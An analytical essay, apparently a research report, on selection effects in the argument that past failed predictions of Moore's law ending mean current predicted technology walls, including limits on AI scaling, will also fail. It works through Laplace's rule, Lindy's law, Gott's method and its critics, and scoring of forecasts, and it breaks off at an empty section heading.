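# Do predicted technology walls always fall? Selection effects in the argument from Moore's law

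## What the argument claims and who makes it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. People have predicted its imminent end for decades, but many of the dates they gave have passed and chips have kept gaining transistors. People in the chip industry joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Many people seriously conclude that the latest prediction will fail because the earlier ones did. Some now apply the same reasoning to AI scaling, the improvement of AI models through more computing power, data and parameters.

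People usually credit the joke to Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, whom Cross quoted in *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a survey of the future of computing that The Economist ran in March 2016. Lee probably did not coin it, and who did is unknown. McLellan (2016), in *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law*, called it a good joke that he "had forgotten" until he read the magazine. A year earlier, a reader commenting on a Slashdot post by HughPickens.com, *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, had offered it as "Moore's Meta-Law", with a doubling every eighteen months. In 2022, *Dawani's Law*, a post on Seth's Blog, attached another name to it.

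In this report, a wall is a predicted limit at which a measured trend in a technology stops or slows sharply. An obituary is a public statement that a trend, usually Moore's law, has ended or will end by a given time. The argument from failed obituaries is the inference that because earlier predictions of a wall were wrong, the present one will be wrong too.

### Transistors, nodes and Moore's two forecasts

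A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. Current stands for a 1 and no current for a 0. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Cross reported that by 2014 one of Intel's server chips had more than 5 billion.

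Chipmakers introduce smaller transistors in generations called nodes, which have names such as 28 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). These numbers no longer correspond to a physical length. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* reports that at the 5 nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires are 36 nm apart. The difference matters when judging claims that Moore's law is dead. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nm wide, so anyone who reads "5 nm" as a measurement will think chipmakers have only about two dozen atoms left to work with. The real structures are much larger, although they too must stop shrinking at some point.

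In 1965 the magazine Electronics asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the business. He answered in terms of the cost per component. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the expense of making and packaging it, so each component gets cheaper. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some size the rejects push the cost per component back up. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components in between. That number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore claimed it had been doubling every year.

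Moore drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the line began at a single component, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points. Moore then extended the line by a decade. Ten annual doublings multiply a number by 1,024, which takes a circuit of about 64 components to about 65,000, the figure he gave for 1975. In the passage that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reprints, he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. He later attributed his success to a lucky guess.

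When the ten years were up, Moore went back to his forecast and took the growth apart. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, as Moore (1975) noted in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. A fivefold reduction in each direction gives something like 25 times the density, which is nowhere near the 65,000-fold increase in complexity that he was trying to explain. Larger chips supplied another part. The rest came from what he called cleverness, by which he meant squeezing wasted space out of the layout. Designers had by then used up most of the wasted space, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. (The eighteen months in some versions of the law, and of the joke, come from his Intel colleague Dave House, who was talking about computer performance.)

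Moore himself was the first person to forecast a slowdown in Moore's law. He identified a source of growth that was running out and predicted how its loss would change the rate, and the rate changed as he predicted. Nobody counts this among the predictions of the law's death, because "Moore's law" came to mean the slower rate.

### Three strengths of the argument

The bare inference appears often in the press. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* moves in two sentences from noting that many technologists have forecast the law's demise to concluding that the growth of computing will continue. Fortune (2024) recalled that some experts had predicted the law would end in 2010, when the leading node was 28 nm, and that others had then predicted 2020 and 5 nm; chipmakers went past both. When Moore himself gave the law another ten to fifteen years in 2007, javipas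 shared the news on Slashdot in *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, remarking that Moore had predicted the end before and been wrong.

Written out, every version begins with the same two premises:

1. Over several decades, people predicted that Moore's law would end by a given date or at a given size.
2. Those dates and sizes came and went, and the trend continued.

A third premise has to connect this record to the prediction now on the table, and there are at least three candidates for it:

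- Strong form: predicted walls always fall. Therefore the wall now predicted will fall.
- Moderate form: a history of false alarms sets a baseline, and a new alarm has to beat that baseline with better reasons than the old ones had. Therefore, unless it comes with such reasons, expect the trend to continue.
- Causal form: the predictions failed because engineers replaced each exhausted technique with another, and they will do so again. Therefore the trend will outlast the technique that is now running out.

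G. Dan Hutcheson, a semiconductor analyst, comes closest to the strong form. In 1996 he and his father, J. D. Hutcheson, wrote in Scientific American that people were again asking whether progress would end, now that a new factory cost more than a billion dollars and transistor densities were nearing their theoretical limits. They described the industry's past as an obstacle course in which no obstacle had turned out to be the "dreaded showstopper". In a second article, in 2004, Hutcheson wrote that physics may pose barriers but people overcome them. His commentary on the two articles, *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* (Chip History, about 2017), is much blunter. He compares belief in "Moore's Wall" to a conspiracy theory because, he says, no evidence will ever shake people who are sure that the industry is about to hit a wall "that has never appeared". He puts his own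 record on the question at 38 to 0.

The 1996 article was more guarded than that. It said that the cost of storing a bit could eventually begin to rise permanently, and that this would change how chip companies do business. People seem to have become more confident as more predicted walls fell. The strong form of the argument is the easiest of the three to refute, since a single lasting wall would be enough. It also counts all forecasts equally, whatever their content, so a physicist's calculation about leaking current counts the same as a columnist's hunch.

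The moderate form avoids both problems. A writer using the name Veedrac defended it in 2021 against a widespread view that chip progress had stalled and would soon hold AI back. Transistor density had followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart for fifty years, and it had grown about 300-fold since one confident warning from around 2000. Veedrac argued that this record is a reason to be cautious about any new warning that has no better kind of justification than the old ones. Veedrac also wrote that Moore's law will end, and that the record does not rule out it ending soon or suddenly.

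Most informed optimists seem to hold a view like this. Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, a 2012 survey of engineers and analysts, found an overwhelming consensus that there would be a stumbling block in about a decade. Its author accepted that the physical limits would one day prove real, but told readers not to be surprised if people looked back on the prediction in twenty years and laughed. Karin Strauss's *The end of Moore's law?* (Microsoft Research, 2015) likewise treats the existence of a limit as beyond dispute and locates the disagreement in how close engineers can get to it. Moore reasoned in the same way in 2007 but reached the opposite conclusion. He said that for as long as he could remember, the fundamental limits had looked two or three generations away and engineers had got round them. He nevertheless expected something "fairly fundamental" within ten to fifteen years, because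 he thought his reasons outweighed the record of false alarms.

What counts as a better reason is the weak point here. Most of those who wrote obituaries presumably thought that they had one.

The causal form of the argument offers an explanation of why the earlier forecasts failed. Mike Mayberry, who ran manufacturing research at Intel, said in the 2012 survey that a single technology does run into limits, but that the industry had been modifying its technology every five or seven years for forty years, and he saw no end to its ability to do so. On this account, a forecaster could correctly predict the limits of one technology and still be wrong about the trend. Chipmakers had, for example, replaced aluminium wiring with copper and stretched the silicon crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. When flat transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when switched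 off, Intel stood the channel up as a fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, takes the same idea much further. In Kurzweil's account, the integrated circuit is the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each paradigm improved until it was nearly exhausted, and pressure for more computing then brought on the next. Kurzweil tracks how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, not how many transistors fit on a chip, so Moore's law could end without refuting the claim if another technology continued the growth. Even if Kurzweil is right in the long run, that might not help a company that needs denser chips in three years.

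Unlike the other two forms, Mayberry's version can be partly checked in advance. Intel built its first fin transistor in 2002 and sold the design about nine years later, and McLellan reports that ten years from laboratory to mass production is normal. If a technique will run out in five years, its replacement should therefore already exist somewhere. In 2012 Mayberry could point to about eighteen candidates to succeed the ordinary silicon transistor, with no clear winner. A long list is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than one working device because, as the analyst Linley Gwennap told Cross, building a fancy new transistor in the laboratory is relatively easy, while putting billions of them on a chip at a reasonable cost is very difficult.

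### Selection and the questions left open

All three forms rely on the record in premises 1 and 2, which someone had to compile. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the process that picked the cases an observer sees is related to the outcome the observer is judging. Survivorship bias is the selection effect of looking only at cases that lasted. For example, the bad houses in an old town fell down or were demolished long ago, so visitors see only the ones that lasted and often conclude that people used to build better houses.

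Something similar could be true of failed predictions that Moore's law would end. A forecast that missed makes a good anecdote, while one that came true, like Moore's in 1975, soon reads as ordinary history. The result therefore depends on which forecasts go into the count, and on whether a vague warning of trouble in a decade counts the same as a dated claim about a particular size. The choice of technology raises the same difficulty. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and the 2012 survey named less fortunate industries, citing the absence of commercial supersonic travel and home fusion reactors.

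Whether Moore's law continued also depends on what the law means. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, found that people had stretched it from the best size for a chip to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* notes that the phrase is sometimes used to mean accelerating change in general. A claim that the law has ended can therefore be right about one quantity and wrong about another. According to The Chip Letter, in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, and Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, declared it alive and well.

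Premise 2 also leaves out the rising cost of keeping the trend going. The factories that the Hutchesons described in 1996 cost Intel $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. About twenty years later, Hutcheson put the price at ten times as much and still saw no economic barrier. Gwennap, looking at the same rise in costs, told Cross in 2016 that Moore's law was already over in economic terms.

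## What a run of failed predictions can and cannot show

Suppose for now that the record is accurate, and that people have predicted the end of Moore's law dozens of times and been wrong every time. A standard method in probability theory, about two hundred years old, gives a very high probability that the next prediction will also be wrong. But the method depends on an assumption that does not hold for forecasts about when a trend will end.

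### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the first n balls are all white. If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next ball is white as (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of white draws after adding one extra white ball and one black ball to the count, so it is always less than 1.

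If failed predictions replace the white balls, the next prediction fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. Hutcheson's record of 38 to 0 would give 39/40, or 97.5%.

Even this does not support the strong form of the argument, that predicted walls always fall. By the same rule, after n failures, the chance that the next z predictions all fail is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1) (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). After 38 failures, the chance that the next 39 predictions all fail is only one half, and the probability of an endless run of failures is zero. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided the zero by giving the hypothesis of an unbroken run a starting probability of one half, which 38 failures would raise to 39/40. That starting point makes sense for a mathematical conjecture, which may well have no exceptions.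 For transistors, it would mean starting from even odds that their number can double forever, which hardly anyone on either side believes.

A worse problem is that forecasts about the same trend are not fresh trials, as draws from the urn are. Suppose a trend lasts exactly 60 years, and every year, starting in year 0, someone predicts that it will end within ten years. By year 55, the forecasts from years 0 to 45 have expired, and all 46 were wrong. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 47/48, about 98%, that the forecast made in year 55 will also be wrong, but that forecast is right because the trend has only five years left.

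Every forecast resolved before the trend ends is a failure, whether we check in year 55 or any other year. The forecasts from years 0 to 49 fail and those from years 50 to 59 succeed, but nobody can confirm a success until the trend ends. In year 55 the record would look the same if the trend were going to last another thousand years. The run of failures therefore shows little more than that the trend has survived for 55 years, which everyone already knew.

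Laplace's rule assumes that the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. But if a trend ends for good, all the failed forecasts of its end come before all the successful ones.

The count of 46 also depends partly on how often the forecast was made. If someone had made the same ten-year forecast every month, there would be 541 failures by year 55, and the rule would give 542/543 for the same trend. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imaginary seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the answer falls towards 1/2.

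Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to use the length of time instead of counting trials. If nothing has happened for T years, the chance that nothing happens for another t years is T/(T + t). In year 55 of the imaginary trend, the chance that it survives ten more years is 55/65, or 85%. The new forecast therefore has a 15% chance of being right, about seven times its chance under Laplace's rule.

### Five walls and fifty obituaries

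A defender of the argument might answer that we know not only how long Moore's law lasted but also that engineers overcame particular obstacles along the way, which is evidence about the engineers. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true.

Suppose engineers get past each wall with probability 0.95 on the first hypothesis and 0.7 on the second. If they have passed five independent walls, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.7)^5, or about 4.6 to 1 in favour of the first. Someone who began with even odds should now give the first hypothesis a probability of about 82%. Their probability that engineers will pass the next wall rises modestly, from 82.5% to about 90.5%.

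Now suppose that the five walls produced fifty obituaries, about ten each. Once we know that engineers passed a wall, we also know that everyone who said they would not was wrong. The other forty-five obituaries therefore add nothing, and the ratio is still 4.6 to 1. Counting all fifty as independent would give (0.95/0.7)^50, or about 4 million to 1. (Many wrong forecasts about one wall might show that the forecasters copied one another, but that would not change the ratio.) People who cite the sheer number of obituaries are mostly counting the same few events repeatedly.

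Selection can bring even the ratio of 4.6 down to 1. Suppose an author looks through many technologies and picks one as an example because it passed all of its first five walls. A technology picked this way is certain to have passed five walls under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the example gives no evidence about how often engineers succeed. Sevilla and Erdil apply the same principle to pandemics. If a forecaster starts the record at the first known pandemic, that pandemic should not count as evidence of how often pandemics happen, because the record was bound to include it.

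On these assumptions, the right figure for Moore's law is probably between 1 and 4.6, depending on the extent to which people cite it because it survived.

### Lindy's law

If the trend's age carries most of the information, it makes sense to reason from the age directly. By a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, we should expect a trend of unknown cause to last about as long again as it already has. According to *The Lindy Effect* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and Lindy's, a New York delicatessen.

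The usual way to make the law exact is to assume that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution. The chance of lasting longer than t years is then (m/t)^a, where m is the shortest possible lifetime and a is a positive number. The larger a is, the rarer long lifetimes are. To find the chance that a trend already t years old lasts another s years, divide the chance of reaching age t + s by the chance of reaching age t. The m cancels, which leaves (t/(t + s))^a. The chance that the trend ends within the next s years is therefore

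1 − (t/(t + s))^a.

The choice of a Pareto distribution is not entirely arbitrary. If the mean remaining life is the same multiple p of age at every age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1 + 1/p. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, presents Eliazar's proof. The mean remaining life at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by the height of the curve at t. Setting this equal to p times t and differentiating shows that the chance of ending per year must be (1 + 1/p)/t, which is possible only if the survival curve is a power of t.

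But "about as long again" could refer to the mean or to the median, the point by which there is an even chance that the trend has ended. Under a Pareto distribution, the median remaining life is t × (2^(1/a) − 1), and the mean is t/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1. The median equals t when a is 1, but the mean is then infinite because a small chance of an enormously long life dominates the average. The mean equals t when a is 2, and the median is then about 0.41 times t. As Ord points out, the two versions of the law are incompatible, so anyone who uses it has to pick one.

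The choice makes a large difference to a calculation in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026. He was replying to people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress by saying that every exponential eventually levels off. Alexander dated the era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old. He argued that if we ignore everything else we know, we should expect it to continue for another seven years "on average", with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two more.

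The formula with t = 7, s = 2 and a = 1 gives 1 − 7/9, which is indeed 22%. But with a = 1, the median remaining time is seven years and the average is infinite. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander speaks of a median. A reader who takes "on average" literally needs a = 2, which gives a 1 − (7/9)^2, or about 40%, chance of an end within two years and an even chance of one within 2.9 years. Changing the starting date to 2017, the other date he mentions, has a smaller effect, lowering the 22% to 18%. Alexander himself wondered what a Pareto distribution could even mean in the case of AI.

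Here is the same formula applied to Moore's law, with its age counted from Moore's 1965 article.

| Year | Age in years | Chance of ending within ten years, a = 1 | Chance of ending within ten years, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 1995 | 30 | 25% | 44% |
| 2007 | 42 | 19% | 35% |
| 2026 | 61 | 14% | 26% |

Whether the rule did badly in 1975 depends on whether the slowdown Moore forecast that year counts as an end. Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. By that standard, the present trend began around 1975 and now has a 16% or 30% chance of ending within ten years. None of these figures is close to the roughly 2% one might infer from the many failed predictions of the trend's end.

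### Gott's argument and his critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the Berlin Wall's age to predict how much longer it would stand. When he visited in 1969, the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the time of his visit, so there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that middle half and a third of its age at the end. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts that Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

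*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993) turned the idea into a general method. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's lifetime, the chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y), which is the Pareto formula with a = 1. Alexander illustrates the same point with a geyser. An eruption within the hour seems likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour would mean that you had arrived at an extraordinary moment.

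Gott usually gave 95% ranges for how much longer something would last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age, and they have mostly been right. He listed the 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that of the 313 world leaders in power that day, 94.55% had stayed within theirs, with one case left to settle. But the ranges are very wide. For Moore's law, the 95% range runs from about 19 more months to 2,379 more years.

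The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that such tests prove almost nothing. In a second paper under the same title, Caves (2008) agrees that if you pick plays, leaders, dogs or anything else without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But he argues that it doesn't follow that a particular thing of known age has an even chance of lasting as long again. In his method, you start with what you already believed about how long things of that kind last, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. The assumption that you are not at a special moment has no effect on the result.

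To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die sooner, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

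Caves found one set of prior beliefs that justifies Gott's rule for a thing of known age. The prior probability of a total lifetime T must be proportional to 1/T^2, which amounts to having no idea of any time scale. He concluded that the rule is the best available bet when you cannot identify a time scale, but a poor one when you can, as with dogs.

Ord distinguishes balanced estimates from accurate ones, which helps explain why the rule can look better than it is. Suppose you estimate a person's remaining years by their present age, once in every year of their life. Exactly half of the estimates will be too high and half too low, even though human lifetimes do not follow Lindy's law, but most will be badly wrong. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a post about the wheeled changing huts that swimmers used from about 1735 to the 1920s, applies a similar check to an obsolete technology.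 Doubling the huts' age would have given their total lifespan to within 25% for only about a quarter of the time they were in use. Simple arithmetic gives the same fraction for anything that ends.

For Moore's law we can identify a scale. With a = 1, the formula gives an even chance that the law lasts until 2087. That would take about thirty more doublings, or a billion times as many transistors on a chip. Shrinking the 48 nm and 36 nm spacings of the 5 nm node to the 0.2 nm width of a silicon atom would increase the number of transistors by a factor of roughly 43,000. That is only about fifteen doublings, or thirty years, and a chip built that way would not work. Larger chips and stacked layers would have to supply the rest. The formula does not account for the size of atoms, so its more distant figures for Moore's law deserve little trust. A ten-year figure is safer because it does not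 require anything so plainly out of reach.

### Falling, constant and rising hazards

The disagreement between Gott and Caves is easier to analyze using the hazard rate, the chance that a trend ends in the next year given that it has lasted until now. Under Lindy's law, the hazard falls with age. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives it as a/t at age t for a Pareto distribution. With a = 1, a seven-year-old trend has roughly a one in eight chance of ending in the coming year, and a 61-year-old trend has about a one in sixty chance.

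When a hazard is constant, the chance of failure does not depend on age. An old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay than a new one. The same seems to be true of the very oldest people. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, estimates that anyone past 110 has about a 50% chance of surviving another year, whatever their exact age. Reaching 130 from there is about as likely as tossing twenty heads in a row. If the hazard of Moore's law were constant and known, its long survival would not make it any more likely to continue.

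If the hazard rises with age, then the longer something has lasted, the less time we should expect it to have left. This is normally true of adults below 110, and of a technology that is using up its fixed room for improvement. Rising costs are one reason to suspect that the hazard of Moore's law is rising too.

A long run cannot show which of these is right, since a trend can reach the age of 61 under any of them. Telling them apart ideally requires data on many completed lifetimes. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) uses such data for pieces of Wikipedia text. It fits a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is below 1 if the hazard falls with age, equal to 1 if it is constant and above 1 if it rises. The parameter ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across six groups of content, so the hazard fell with age in all of them. The groups ranged in size from 163 items to more than 4,000, whereas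 Moore's law is a single item whose lifetime is not complete.

Even if a large sample shows that old technologies tend to last, the reason could be that age strengthens them or that the weak ones have already gone. When a group contains things with different constant hazards, the fragile ones drop out early, so the hazard of the whole group falls even though no member has become sturdier. Ord gives the example of radioactive isotopes, which follow Lindy's law as a group although no individual isotope does.

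Ord then shows that a single observer's uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose a trend has a constant but unknown hazard k, and every value from 0 up to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year the trend survives makes the high values less likely. Averaged over the possible values of k, the chance of lasting beyond t years approaches a multiple of 1/t, which is Lindy's law with a = 1. So the observer should expect a longer remaining life for the trend as it ages, even though k has not changed.

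The result partly holds even if the hazard is rising. If the hazard grows in proportion to a power of age, say k times t^b with k again unknown, the long-run outcome is a Pareto distribution with a = b + 1. A hazard that rises in proportion to age itself has b = 1, so a = 2. For AI scaling, the 22% figure therefore suits someone who thinks the danger of a wall is about the same each year, and the 40% figure suits someone who thinks it grows steadily as the trend ages. For Moore's law over the next ten years, the figures are 14% and 26%.

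However, Lindy's law fails if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades away in the long run if we can be sure that the hazard is above some minimum. Counting more failed predictions would not help us find out whether either condition holds, but evidence about how the technology works can. For example, an engineer might ask how many ways of improving it remain untried, and whether each new generation takes more effort than the last.

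### The need for a default, and the trouble with early curves

Supporters of Lindy's law can fairly reply that people often have to plan when nobody understands the mechanism well enough to estimate a hazard. Alexander accepts that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how a disease spreads and how many people can catch it doesn't need Lindy's law. But Alexander argues that a person who claims AI progress will stop short of some level should either produce a model of that kind or accept the law as a default. The philosophers Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, also find faults in the details of Gott's argument but defend its core claim that, in many circumstances, greater age makes a longer future more likely.

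Forecasters often try instead to estimate from the data where the trend will slow. They fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, whose proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where k is the full growth rate, y the present level and L the ceiling. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its full rate. If the ceiling were ten times higher, it would run at 99.9%. Almost any noise in the measurements will hide that difference, so early data give a good estimate of k and almost no information about L.

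In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook drew 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When the points stopped at or before the bend, the software found no answer. When they ran some way past it, the estimates from a thousand attempts ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the points came from further along the curve. Cook obtained even these results by assuming that the forecaster knew for certain that the curve was logistic.

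In practice nobody knows that. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe a family of S-curves that are pure exponentials until they reach half of their ceiling, so even perfect measurements up to that point would not distinguish them. They also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to it as cases came in. Until the real bend arrived, the estimated bend stayed close to the date of the forecast. They suggest that this bias contributed to a long series of wrong forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and Alexander lists similar failures.

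So software that fits sigmoids to a growing trend can behave much like the forecaster in the 60-year example, who announces every year that the end is near. Its early failures show that the method is poor, but not that growth will continue without a bend, because an exponential fitted to the same data can't reveal the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues found that outside knowledge helps. When they supplied the true growth rate in a simulation with a ceiling of 1, the average estimate of the ceiling improved from 0.88 to 1.04. The bad record of forecasts that only extend a curve therefore doesn't count against a forecast that draws on the physics of a device or the size of a market.

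The moderate form of the argument says that a new alarm has to beat a baseline, and this gives that requirement a definite meaning. If the baseline comes from counting failed obituaries, as in the 60-year example, the odds against a new one being right are 47 to 1. The evidence for a wall would then have to be 47 times as likely if the wall is real as if it is not to bring the odds to even. If the baseline comes from the age of Moore's law, the odds against an end within ten years are about 6 to 1 with a = 1, and less than 3 to 1 with a = 2. A good physical argument could plausibly overcome those odds.

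## Which forecasts are counted and how they are scored

Hutcheson's tally of 38 to 0 covers only predictions that progress in chips will stop. Forecasters also predict that trends will continue, and they can be wrong about that too. Sorting forecasts by what the forecaster expected and what happened gives four outcomes.

| | The limit arrived | The limit did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster predicted a limit | Correct warning, such as Moore's 1975 forecast of slower doubling | False alarm, such as the prediction that Moore's law would end in 2010 |
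| Forecaster predicted continuation | Missed limit, such as the forecasts around 2000 of 10 GHz processors | Correct extrapolation, such as Moore's 1965 forecast of ten more doublings |

A list of false warnings that a technology would hit a wall fills only the top right cell. There could be fifty false warnings and no correct ones, or fifty false and two hundred correct, so the list alone isn't enough to calculate the share of warnings that fail.

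Even if we knew that share, we would not know how seriously to take a new warning. Suppose we follow 100 trends for a decade each, and 20 hit a limit. Forecasters warned of a limit in 18 of those 20 cases, and in 40 of the 80 cases where the trend continued. Most of their warnings, 40 out of 58, were false alarms. Their warnings are still worth taking seriously, because trends with a warning hit a limit 31% of the time, compared with about 5% for trends without one.

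Now suppose they had warned in 72 of the 80 cases where the trend continued. A trend with a warning would hit a limit 20% of the time, the same as any other trend, so the warnings would be worthless. The share of false alarms is 69% in one example and 80% in the other, and few people could detect that difference from anecdotes. The examples differ in how often a trend continued without a warning, which people rarely record.

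### Famous failures

The best-known failed forecasts about technology fall in the same cell of the table. Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both used them to argue against trusting experts who confidently call a technology impossible or distant. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and by the usual account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he ran the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

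The researcher Michael Aird, who largely agreed with the conclusion, replied in 2020 that the cases support it less clearly than they seem to. Rutherford's remarks helped to provoke Szilard, so the forecast contributed to its own failure, and Rutherford may have deliberately played down the possibility. Fermi, when asked, said that by "remote" he meant ten per cent, and a forecast of ten per cent is not disproved when the event happens. Wright's forecast comes from his own account, given in 1908, of something he had once said in private.

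Aird thought the choice of cases mattered more than these details. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same handful of cases, and Aird guessed that people had picked them because they suited the point. If so, he argued, finding four such cases is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time, so the cases are little evidence of how often experts are right. The same is true of a collection of failed predictions that Moore's law would end. People have made so many remarks about the future of chips that a determined collector would find fifty wrong ones almost regardless of how accurate the forecasts were overall.

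Several readers objected. One pointed out that even a tiny sample can be informative, since someone who has no idea how heavy a gram is learns a great deal from weighing a single jelly baby. Aird accepted this but replied that the jelly baby has to be picked from the packet at random. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked cases set a minimum if the pool is small. If there are only 100 technologies as important as aircraft and nuclear weapons, and those two took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies do. Kokotajlo is right, but 2% is far below "usually". For chips, the equivalent minimum is the number of walls that engineers are known to have passed divided by the total number of predicted walls, which nobody has counted.

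Another reader complained that a critic can always find some reason not to count a failed forecast. I find this the most troublesome objection for anyone scoring forecasts that a technology will stop improving, because both sides have this freedom. A defender of the pessimists can excuse nearly every such forecast as conditional, informal or about some other quantity, while a collector of failures can include a columnist's passing remark. The only real protection is to set the rules for counting and scoring before looking at the outcomes.

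Scott Alexander examined the same style of argument in a 2024 essay. People often told him that the fear of AI would come to nothing because some earlier fear had (overpopulation, global cooling, even coffee). He considered several interpretations. If the old case is meant to prove that alarms can be false, it refutes only someone who is completely certain of the new alarm. If it is meant as a reminder that alarms are usually false, the speaker has to show that false alarms outnumber the dangers people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. If it is meant as one piece of evidence among many, it is very weak evidence once we know that the speaker looked for examples on only one side.

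Alexander then realised that he had once approved of Russell's use of the Rutherford story, which has the same form. Anyone who lists failed claims of impossibility should also list correct ones, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

Alexander conceded that showing which kind of error is more common, as he had demanded, is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90% of discussion. This reasonably excuses people who mention failed obituaries in passing, but it is a weak excuse for anyone who gives a figure like 38 to 0. He added that the coffee example may not even be a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met there did help to organise revolutions in England and France.

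In 2026 Alexander drew up a one-sided list himself. The "Hall Of Fame" in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon. Third place goes to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing while actual rates kept falling. Second place goes to the solar power projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, published yearly by the International Energy Agency (Alexander calls it the "World Energy Organization"). Each year the *Outlook* showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but it kept growing. First place goes to a 2026 forecast about AI.

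Alexander uses the list to show that a trend that must eventually flatten need not do so when somebody analyses it. Three good examples are enough to show that, but they can't show how often such forecasts fail, because a forecaster who correctly predicted a flattening would not have qualified for the list. Alexander mentions that the fall in South Korea's birth rate may have flattened in the previous year. If it did, the latest projection of a flattening there may prove right and then belong in a different cell.

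### Scoring a whole list

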